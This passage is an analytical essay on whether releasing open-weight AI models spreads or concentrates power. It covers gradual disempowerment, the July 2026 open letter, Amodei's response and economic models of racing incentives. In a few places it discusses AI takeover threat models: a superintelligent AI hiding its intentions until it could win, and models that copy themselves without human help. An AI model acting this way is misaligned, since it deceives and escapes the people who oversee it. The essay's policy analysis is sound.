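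It isn't obvious why the companies turn against people, though. A fully automated company could trade just as quickly while its AI faithfully served the shareholders, and competition would give it no reason to stop serving them. Critch supposes that nobody really knows what the companies are pursuing, because their objectives are networks of numbers that earlier training shaped for productivity. So the production web requires a failure to give AI the right goals as well as competition. The version with competing countries suggests that companies could also harm people while serving their owners faithfully, by damaging everyone else's air and water. Regulation is the familiar remedy for this problem, but Critch expects it to fail because countries compete too.

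Both stories begin with an open release. In the first, it is a published algorithm. In the faster version, a company releases open-source bargaining software, which others use to build automated organisations. Within about a year, those organisations are building factories that build more factories. Neither story depends on the release being free. If a closed laboratory sold the same management assistant to every company, those slow to adopt it would be under the same pressure. The laboratory could insist that a person approve important decisions, but it would risk losing customers to a less demanding seller.

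Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by the machines. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need staff who can also afford to be customers, and even a destructive ideology needs enough living believers to pass it on. If AI can do all of this work, people lose that protection, and their votes and purchases may lose influence too.

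The economy shows how this might happen. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, that money stops going mainly to workers, who then have less to spend and less influence over what companies make. A company that insists on close human supervision loses to one that doesn't. Companies and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less competitive even before AI can do the work. Political resistance becomes harder too, because the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI has less need to please its citizens.

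Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Rising wages would not rule out either outcome. In a simple model the paper illustrates, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks but collapse before it has taken over the last.

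The change might even be sudden for the people it affects. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how companies combine human and machine workers, companies that mix the two gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. But if the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine companies, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the all-human ones at once. Employment figures might then give little warning.

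Gradual disempowerment requires AI to become a better and cheaper substitute for people across almost the whole economy, including in the jobs that automation creates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The argument also depends on ownership and law being poor replacements for work as sources of human power. Owners can normally control their machines, and voters can tax the owners. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. That is plausible for individual decisions, but less clearly true of broad choices such as tax rates.

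All of this could happen without open weights. A few closed laboratories could displace just as many workers, and because they earn money from use, they have little commercial reason to require customers to keep people involved. Open release mainly makes it cheaper to delegate work to machines and removes the one seller who could have set conditions on their use.

### Digital workers who earn only their running costs

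Openness matters more to Bostrom's argument about digital workers. If an AI can do a job, its owner will keep copying it as long as another copy earns more than it costs in electricity and hardware. Each new copy competes with the existing ones, so earnings fall until a digital worker, working as hard as it can, earns only enough to keep itself running.

An invented example shows why it matters who controls the copies. Suppose each digital bookkeeper costs $2 an hour to run and can earn $50 an hour when there are hardly any. For every thousand copies in use, each copy's hourly earnings fall by $1. If anyone can make copies, people will keep adding them until there are 48,000, each earning $2. If one company controls all the copies, it makes the most profit by stopping at 24,000, when each earns $26. A human bookkeeper who does the same work at the same speed can therefore charge $26 an hour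 if one company controls the copies, but only $2 if anyone can make them.

Open release produces something close to the first case. Competition between closed laboratories would also push prices down, though each could still keep some profit. People would gain as customers, getting twice as much bookkeeping at a thirteenth of the price, but that would do little for someone with only their labour to sell. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that wages will fall below what people need to live on if AI workers multiply faster than factories and other physical capital. The owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, energy or land, would then collect much of the income.

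Bostrom is mainly concerned here that the digital workers' welfare may suffer. Unlike the argument about wages, this concern depends on the workers being capable of experience. He doubts that national laws could protect them, because software can move to a more permissive country much more easily than people can. A single world authority could set a limit everywhere, but he thinks openness makes such an authority less likely. He admits that it is hard to predict where the process would end, and that choices made after advanced AI arrives might matter most. He worries about a world too divided to make those choices, where the programs that spread best may not be the ones with lives worth living.

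## The case that openness spreads power and checks the strongest

Defenders of openness worry about a world in which one company, government or machine makes the decisions and nobody else can stop it. They see competition as protection against that outcome, and open release as a way to keep the competition going. They worry about this more than about Bostrom's concern, a world too divided to make joint decisions.

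### Many AIs or one

OpenAI's founders started from this worry. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of the press release at the time, in which the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site does not include the condition "safely".

Elon Musk told Steven Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". In a longer extract in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he imagined each person's AI as an extension of that person, much as email and phone apps already are. Sam Altman, in an answer about Dr. Evil that Slate Star Codex quotes, argued that humanity contains its bad members because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs to contain a bad actor in the same way. He feared a single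 AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Musk added that a well-meaning owner would not remove the danger, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal the system. In an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, he called wide distribution the best available option, but he didn't think it was enough by itself. He also wanted a fast link between brains and computers, so that people would merge with their AIs and no separate machine would be left to control.

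Altman's remedy assumes that defence among equals is fairly easy, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people hold AIs of equal strength, and 50 of them attack while the other 950 defend together. If one defender can stop one attacker, the defenders have 900 to spare. If stopping each attacker takes 20 defenders, they need 1,000 and fall short. That ratio reflects the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Now suppose one owner has an AI 2,000 times as strong as anyone else's. The other 999 people can't stop it together, even if defence is as easy as attack, so Altman had good reason to fear an overwhelming AI.

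Both men still talk this way. Musk said he fully supported the 2026 letter described below, according to 杨's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports Altman's concern that a few powerful companies dominate AI, although his company now keeps its best models closed.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open models (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

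The economic argument for openness is that open weights strengthen competition. A hospital or start-up can build on a published model instead of training its own, keep control of its data, and switch suppliers. Companies then compete over chips, cloud services and applications as well as models, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. This argument is standard economics and fairly convincing, but it leaves open whether cheaper AI is safer. That depends partly on whether free models also make racing to develop AI less profitable.

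The letter also denies that closed models are safe by default. Outsiders can break into them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. If a country relies on a few such models, each one is a single point of failure. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had just been offline for nearly three weeks because a dispute over a security vulnerability led the American government to impose export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). People running a model on their own machines would have kept working. But if the vulnerability was as serious as the White House thought, being able to withdraw the models was an advantage. Open models can also have a common point of failure, because many descend from a few originals and may inherit the same flaw.

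The third claim is that more people can test and strengthen a model if they can inspect it. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, objects that a programmer can read source code line by line, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. On this view, the letter has shown only that people can test open models, which is a weaker reason to trust them than being able to read them. Testing is still valuable, and researchers with the weights can do more of it without the developer's permission. Fixing the flaws they find is harder, because old copies of the model stay in use.

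The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights they release, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's staff had found this that same month, when closed models refused to help them investigate the break-in. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), they instead used a version of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that Nvidia had compressed. Nvidia could compress the model and Hugging Face could use it without needing permission from each other or Z.ai.

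Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the letter defended distillation as a normal way to improve models. The letter distinguishes this from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" but doesn't specify how the two differ. Distillation matters for the spread of power because it helps followers keep up with the closed laboratories.

### Who signed and what they stood to gain

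The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three leading sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown.

That division lasted about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) already listed OpenAI among 32 signatories on 25 July, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google joined over the weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is the same letter with an updated list of signatories, had more than 270 names by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate response.

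Most of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Forlini notes that these customers will matter more to Nvidia if OpenAI and Anthropic switch to their own chips. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, welcomed the pressure on prices. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Huxiu says the two firms set up.

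Anthropic had interests that conflicted with open release. It sells access to closed models and was preparing to offer shares to the public. According to The Next Web, the White House had also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Yet the letter's signatories included Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's largest investor.

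OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, though their signatures look more telling than the others' because free models compete with what they sell. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to discourage the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Signatories weren't asked to publish their best models, and the letter even recommends keeping "frontier-scale capability" for the hardest problems and using cheaper models for everything else. That would suit a company that sells its frontier model and gives away a smaller one.

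### What the alternative might be

Restricting open models would leave plenty of competition between the large laboratories. But people who worry about concentrated power argue that a few suppliers could still acquire power that customers, voters and smaller countries couldn't resist. Brookings warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulators and use it to keep newcomers out. A government could also be the dominant power, by running the strongest AI itself or by controlling the few companies that do.

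Alexander doubted in Slate Star Codex that this danger justified the risks of openness. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google then overtook Microsoft. Governments also break up companies that grow too powerful. A company could avoid being broken up only if its AI became strong enough to defeat the state before the state noticed, and AI advancing that suddenly would be reckless to publish anyway.

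His reply applies better to companies than to governments, because no higher authority can break up a powerful state. It also leaves out a slower route to power, in which a company gains influence over officials and becomes too useful to challenge long before it could defeat an army.

Open release doesn't always weaken the strongest actors, however. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company that controls its model can refuse a government's demands, though the government may punish it. Once a model is public, any government with enough hardware can use it for surveillance without asking anyone. Citizens can use the same model, but they don't have the government's data centres or its records about them.

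### Hibbard's case for watching the giants

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He disagrees with Alexander about a hard takeoff, but also disagrees that a slow takeoff would produce many AIs of roughly equal power.

Hibbard expects the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The AI that wins the race will already be using those resources efficiently, so it will have little room for a sudden leap in intelligence. Intelligence also requires knowledge, which an AI can gather only as fast as it can interact with the world. Hibbard concludes that a large secret project would be hard to hide, and that governments could find and stop an amoral developer if the public demanded it. But he thinks a slow takeoff would still favour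 the leaders, because more intelligence earns more money, which buys more intelligence. He therefore thinks a few large AIs will shape society.

Hibbard therefore wants openness so that the public can see what the biggest AIs are doing, whereas Musk and Altman wanted it to give everyone an AI. "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" he asks. He most fears AI that works persuasion into ordinary conversation for paying clients, much as free internet services already sell influence over their users. Alexander had trusted governments to regulate such abuses, but Hibbard thinks AI is so complicated that companies could easily capture the regulators unless an informed public was watching.

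This version of the argument holds even if power never spreads evenly, which makes it stronger than Altman's. But it supports open weights less directly, because a company could publish its weights and still hide how it was using the model to influence people, and a law could force it to disclose those uses without requiring it to publish the weights. Hibbard's plan for catching Dr. Amoral also works best against someone training a large model. Altering a published model takes far less computing, so it would be much easier to hide.

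### A defence of openness at the frontier

The 2026 letter mostly defends open models in general. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, defends publishing the most capable ones. Weeks before it appeared, OpenAI had released an open model, followed two days later by the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta, long a champion of open models, had delayed its largest model. The commentary argues that an unspoken agreement was forming among companies to publish older capabilities and charge for the newest.

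It predicts that this arrangement will lead to "digital feudalism". Businesses and public agencies will have to automate their work with tools that they rent from a handful of companies and can't inspect or adapt. By August 2025 people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Experts in medicine or law could do the same with frontier models if they had the weights.

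The commentary accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that the developer's safeguards are only one layer of protection. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. It supports restricting a model only if evidence gives reasonable confidence that the model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures couldn't reduce. It would still let governments require outside testing before release and a written account of the decision.

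Part of the commentary's evidence is now out of date. It held that the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages, but within a year OpenAI models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because if a release can't be undone, waiting for strong evidence of harm may mean waiting until the harm has happened. Defenders of openness can answer that a monopoly on advanced AI might be just as hard to undo. The commentary also acknowledges that openness at the frontier may not last, because training could become so expensive that only a few rich companies can afford it, and they may stop sharing their models.

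### Rivalry that exposes faults

Bostrom and Alexander treat competition mainly as pressure to hurry. Defenders of competition think its effect depends on what customers and rivals can see. A company can gain by skipping tests and hiding the result if nobody outside it can examine the product. Hibbard's example is Volkswagen, which was able to misdescribe what its emissions software did because the software was a trade secret. When outsiders can examine a product, competitors have a reason to look for faults and publicise them.

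In the invented two-firm race from the first section, a firm facing a careful rival could expect 63 by cutting its safety work and 50 by keeping it up. Suppose outsiders now inspect each product before anyone buys it. They have a one-in-three chance of noticing if its maker cut corners, and customers then turn to the other firm if its product passes. Against a careful rival, a firm can now expect 42 from cutting corners and still 50 from taking care. Against a careless rival, it can expect about 18 from cutting corners and 22 from taking care. The race to the bottom disappears, although the firms want the prize as much as before. If the inspectors noticed only one time in ten, a firm would still do better by cutting corners.

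Open release lets more people inspect a model, but most of them start after others have downloaded it. Their findings may hurt sales of the developer's next product without protecting anyone from the model already released. A laboratory could instead give auditors early access to a closed model, which would put some of the same pressure on the developer without releasing the weights.

### What has to be true

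Altman's argument holds only if published models stay close to the strongest closed ones and give their users real power. The second condition is doubtful when a few companies own most of the computing capacity, because someone who can run ten million copies of a model has more power than someone who can run ten.

The comparison with a mostly good humanity holds only if AIs do what their owners want and fail independently. If most of the defenders' AIs descend from one model with a hidden fault, those AIs may all fail at once, however many there are. Even reliable AIs will protect people only if offence doesn't have too great an advantage over defence.

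Hibbard's argument doesn't require equal power, but it does require that inspection reveal the faults and abuses that matter, and that the public be willing to act on them. The economic version also requires customers to care about those faults. A buyer who wants a model without safeguards won't punish a developer for leaving them out, and competition will lead developers to supply one.

The case also depends on which danger seems greater, losing control of AI or letting a few companies control it. People who expect AI to remain controllable have more reason to worry about who controls it, while those who think a crowded race will probably end in an uncontrollable AI may accept a few dominant companies as the lesser evil, as Alexander did in 2015.

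## The case that the danger lies in the frontier race, not in open release

Some people who fear a race to build powerful AI are not very worried about open models. They think the outcome depends on what a few leading developers do, and that an open model released months later changes little. They disagree among themselves about who is racing and whether anyone should race at all.

### Alexander's change of mind

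Scott Alexander, who invented Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral in 2015, is now neutral on open weights. One reason he gives in his August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten is that training takes so much computing power that downloading a model doesn't make someone a frontier laboratory.

He gives two more reasons not to fear an open model taking over. First, nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, so the big companies don't have a safe situation for hobbyists to ruin. Second, if the companies do solve that problem, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the best open ones, and the trustworthy closed models could use that time to warn people and prepare defences. His estimate is close to the average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models that the research group Epoch AI has found since 2023, with the Chinese models behind.

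The frontier labs' lead over open models helps only if those labs solve the problem first. If they don't, their own models are the greater threat because they are stronger than the open ones. Either way, Alexander doesn't see open models as the main route to a takeover.

He worries more about criminals, but he would still wait for a first small disaster before restricting anything. He thinks the public resents preparing for threats and overreacts once they arrive, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting would be too late. He thinks early action is justified against a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it could win, but not against hacking, because governments would ban open models long before hackers brought down the internet. He makes the same argument about biological attacks. Most have killed nobody, and AI will make them twice as deadly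 before it makes them a thousand times deadlier. He thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments panic.

Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after AI makes them somewhat deadlier but before it makes them far deadlier. To illustrate with invented numbers, if deadliness doubles every two months, going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly gives a warning period of about 18 months. If people attempt one attack every two years on average, there is a 47% chance of no attempt in that period. But Alexander argues that AI would probably also make attacks more frequent. With two attempts a year, the chance of no attempt falls to 5%. He also expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

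*AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, predicts instead that governments won't respond in earnest until something catastrophic happens or people get badly hurt, and cites the mild reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face. Another weakness of Alexander's plan is that a ban would stop new releases but leave old copies in use. The plan works only if the models already in circulation are still just slightly dangerous when the warning comes.

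### How much protection computing power gives

Epoch AI reports that in a single year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also found that final training runs account for less than half of what developers spend on computing for research and development, so someone who downloads a model would still have to pay for the experiments needed to design a better one.

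Developers with less computing power have followed the leaders more closely than many people expected, though. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier. Days later Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, as The Decoder reports. Early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models. One explanation, from Interconnects, is that AI caught on later in China, so laboratories there can use a larger share of their computing power for training. Kimi K3 therefore weakens the claim that only the richest companies can get close to the frontier, but not the claim that they stay ahead.

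Alexander's remark that people can use open models but not improve on them is also becoming less true. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes Locus, an automated researcher that the start-up Intology built using a Claude model. On a test of how much an AI system can improve an open-weight model, Locus scored 44.7%, while the Claude model alone scored 34.1%. Given more computing power, Locus trained versions of a small Qwen model that together beat the version Alibaba's staff had produced. But that model has only 1.7 billion weights, so improving it is a long way from building a rival to Claude.

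The computing limit also depends on who downloads the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is spread among many owners and busy with other work, but a large cloud company or a rich state could redirect some of it. The limit therefore keeps hobbyists out of the frontier race, but is much less certain to keep out a government that has plenty of chips and lacks a good model to start from.

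### AI that improves AI

The LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 24 November 2026) focuses on a more specific danger, recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, until one is too capable for anyone to contain. Danielms argues that today's open models can't start this process because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work for long enough unaided. Smaller laboratories couldn't use them to start it either, because the research takes too much computing. On this view, the urgent task is to stop development at the frontier, which doesn't require banning open models. Danielms doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves, and so looks to government action, including a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development.

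The post discloses at the start that its author works for a company that serves open-weight models. That company would benefit if regulators left open models alone and restricted the closed ones it competes with, which is a reason to check the post's claims against other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration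 over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. So competition between laboratories also limits what the public can learn about the process danielms fears. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

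This supports the post's claim that closed laboratories are already using AI to speed up AI research. It gives less support to the claim that their internal models are probably getting further ahead of open ones, because METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past. Faster progress at one company widens the gap only if its followers don't speed up too.

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, adds that the loss of control is deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over the next two years, leaving people mainly to read results and review reports. A company could do this without publishing anything.

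Open models matter more if the pause danielms wants takes place. If the leaders stop and the best open developer is six months behind but keeps going at the same speed, it will reach their level six months later, and can then pass it if it has the computing power. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* similarly argues that open models may be much riskier in scenarios where the frontier slows down. A lasting pause would therefore have to apply to anyone who reached the limit, including developers who publish their weights. This is consistent with the post's title, which says only that open models are not the *immediate* problem.

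### Amodei and the secret model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about a race between states. In late July 2026, after declining to sign the open letter in defence of open weights, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That fear applies whether or not the government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

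An army could save money by starting from a published model, so openness is slightly relevant. But everyone else could download the same model, so it wouldn't by itself put one government ahead of the rest, which is what worries Amodei.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious faults. He thinks open models may be riskier here, because developers can't monitor them or take them back. Even so, he opposes barring American companies from using Chinese open models, as American officials were reportedly considering. The ban would restrict only law-abiding American businesses, so it would be unlikely to stop terrorists or hostile governments.

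Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Governments should also require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones. The testing would have to be worldwide to work, and he thinks China might agree to at least some of it because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

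Amodei and danielms agree that open release is not the central problem, but their remedies conflict. Amodei wants to hold back China's developers so that America keeps its lead, while danielms wants to stop the leading American developers, including Amodei's company, Anthropic. Anthropic does support some restraint, however. Axios reports that it joined more than 1,100 AI employees in asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

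Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its sales. It had never released an open-weight model, and Axios described it as the only company defending the business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argued that its proposals amounted to a ban. Axios also reported that critics considered distillation a standard part of AI development, and thought Anthropic was badly placed to complain about copying after settling a $1.5 billion copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

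Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would have shielded American companies from competition, that he opposed it, and that he had held the same views for years. His opposition is a good answer to the charge that he wanted the ban, but a weaker defence of his other proposals, because restricting chips and distillation would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and the companies on the other side had money at stake too.

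Mandatory testing looks more even-handed because it would burden Anthropic too, but its effect depends on whether an open model could pass. Alexander found the statement ambiguous on this. It praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. *AI #179 Part 2*, which defends the statement, holds that nothing can make an open frontier model safe, because users can remove its safeguards. If that is right, a strict test would block every open model above a certain ability, and the critics would be right about the effect even if they were wrong about the motive. Amodei prefers to let testing settle the question. He points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open releases safer.

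### When release itself becomes the main danger

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, accepts part of this case but sets a limit to it. The post's main concern is AI taking control from people, which it considers roughly 30% likely. It argues that open models reduce this risk because they let researchers outside the companies study and retrain powerful systems, and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

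The post argues for tolerating terrible harm for the sake of these benefits. It estimates that open models capable of significantly helping amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID, which the post says killed around 30 million people. It puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 implies a chance of about 0.3%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID. The author would not campaign for such releases, but thinks that people focused on AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either.

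One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, the world could get most of the research benefit without anyone openly releasing a model near the frontier. The author agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. The post also says the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

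The balance changes as models become more capable. According to the post, release will probably be harmful once a model can significantly accelerate AI research, meaning perhaps 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms. A second threshold is the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, which means that a model can copy itself to new machines and keep itself running without human help. A third, given with less confidence, is the ability to speed up the development of new biological weapons.

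Alexander's reassurance depends on the gap between open and closed models, but these thresholds are absolute, so an open model that always stays six months behind will still cross them six months after the closed models do. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace measures something different from the post's 1.5, because it covers overall improvement on certain tasks at a company with its own researchers and chips. But if the best closed models are near the first threshold in late 2026, open models could reach it during 2027.

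The need for computing power would still give some protection at that point, because a model that speeds up research is most useful to someone who can afford to run the experiments. It would give much less protection against a model that can copy itself, because running a copy takes less computing power than training a successor.

The post suggests that large companies and governments probably won't want to publish models this capable. *Open Weight Durability* likewise warns that open releases may not continue, because training keeps getting more expensive and the releases don't pay for themselves. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) instead predicts that if the United States banned strong open models, another country would eventually train and publish one, because training a model near the frontier costs relatively little compared with running one for millions of users.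 A developer could also cross the threshold accidentally by underestimating what its model can do.

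## Whether free models make companies race harder

A good free model takes customers away from companies that charge for theirs. Those companies may then see less point in training a better model, or they may hurry to train one before the free model overtakes theirs. Either reaction can make commercial sense, depending largely on what the company would earn without a better model.

### What a closed developer can charge

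Jessica Taylor set out the case for the first reaction under the username jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on LessWrong. In Taylor's model, one company sells a closed model and everyone can use the best open model for nothing. Let *f*(*x*) be what a customer gains per day from a model that cost *x* to train. If the open model cost *x* and the closed one cost *y*, no customer will pay more than *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) a day for the closed one, because the open model already provides *f*(*x*) for free. With *n* customers over *m* days, the company can therefore earn at most

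*nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*))

and this falls as the open model improves. Taylor didn't find this surprising. Patents and copyright exist because people invest less in things that others can get for free.

In an invented example, a company has a million customers over 300 days. The free model is worth $1.00 a day to each customer, the company's model is worth $1.50, and an upgraded version would be worth $1.80. The company can charge the difference, which is $0.50 a day now and $0.80 after upgrading, so upgrading immediately adds $90 million in revenue. If instead the free model's value rises to $1.60 after day 100, an upgraded company can charge only $0.20 from then on, and a company that kept its old model can charge nothing because the free one is better.

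| | Income with the old model | Income with the upgrade | The upgrade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free model stays at $1.00 | $150 million | $240 million | $90 million |
| Free model rises to $1.60 after day 100 | $50 million | $120 million | $70 million |

If the upgrade costs $80 million to train, it is worth doing in the first case but not in the second. A company that expects the free model to improve may therefore cancel the upgrade.

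This happens only if the free model overtakes the company's own model. If the free model rose only to $1.50, the company's income without the upgrade would still fall to $50 million, but the upgrade would add the full $90 million. So an open model that stays behind makes the business less attractive to enter but doesn't change how much an established company gains from its next model.

Taylor's model has only one closed company because two companies with identical AI models would keep undercutting each other until the price was close to zero. Real companies avoid this partly by specialising, for instance in programming, and Taylor suggests treating each speciality as a small monopoly.

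### A smaller gain but a greater need

The same figures support the main objection. Suppose the upgrade costs $60 million and the company also owes its lenders $55 million over the 300 days. While the free model stays at $1.00, the company can skip the upgrade, pay its lenders and keep $95 million, so managers who would rather go slowly can do so. Once the free model improves, the company ends up $5 million short if it skips the upgrade and makes a $5 million profit if it doesn't. The net gain from upgrading has fallen from $30 million to $10 million, but the company now needs the upgrade to pay its lenders and stay in business.

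One reply to Taylor described a company like this, which would rather not advance AI as fast as possible but does so when open models threaten its income. Taylor answered that a dislike of advancing AI wouldn't change the conclusion if it grew in proportion to the company's lead over the open model, as revenue does. That proportion fails when bankruptcy is possible, because a company that falls slightly short of what it owes can lose everything. But the pressure to race also has a limit. If the upgrade cost $80 million, the company would fail with or without it, and its lenders might prefer it to stop. Free models are therefore most likely to speed up companies that have large debts and can still just about stay ahead.

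Closed developers also have some protection from sudden loss of income, because model weights alone are not a finished service. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, points out that customers also pay for hosting, software tools, security and a supplier they can hold responsible. He cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text processed there, although they cost around six times as much as open models that reached about 90% of their performance. If each customer in the example would pay an extra $0.30 a day for such services, the company could still charge $0.20 a day for its old model after day 100, and the upgrade would again add $90 million.

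Taylor's model also assumes a fixed number of customers. People who build software around an open model may later want a stronger closed one, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that publicly reusable resources can make it easier to adopt a competing model. If cheap AI attracted enough new users to double the company's customers after day 100, the upgrade would add $110 million, more than it added before the free model improved.

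Other replies argued that a release could speed up rivals by letting them study the model and train their own more cheaply, and by giving more engineers experience with advanced systems. Taylor had listed easier training among the things the theoretical model left out. Easier training counteracts the loss of revenue, so the effect on a particular company depends on whether what it learns from the release outweighs the revenue it loses. Another commenter thought that founders of AI companies are unusually confident, so poor prospects would take a long time to discourage them. Their investors may be less patient, since a company with little hope of a monopoly has less to offer in return for a very large investment.

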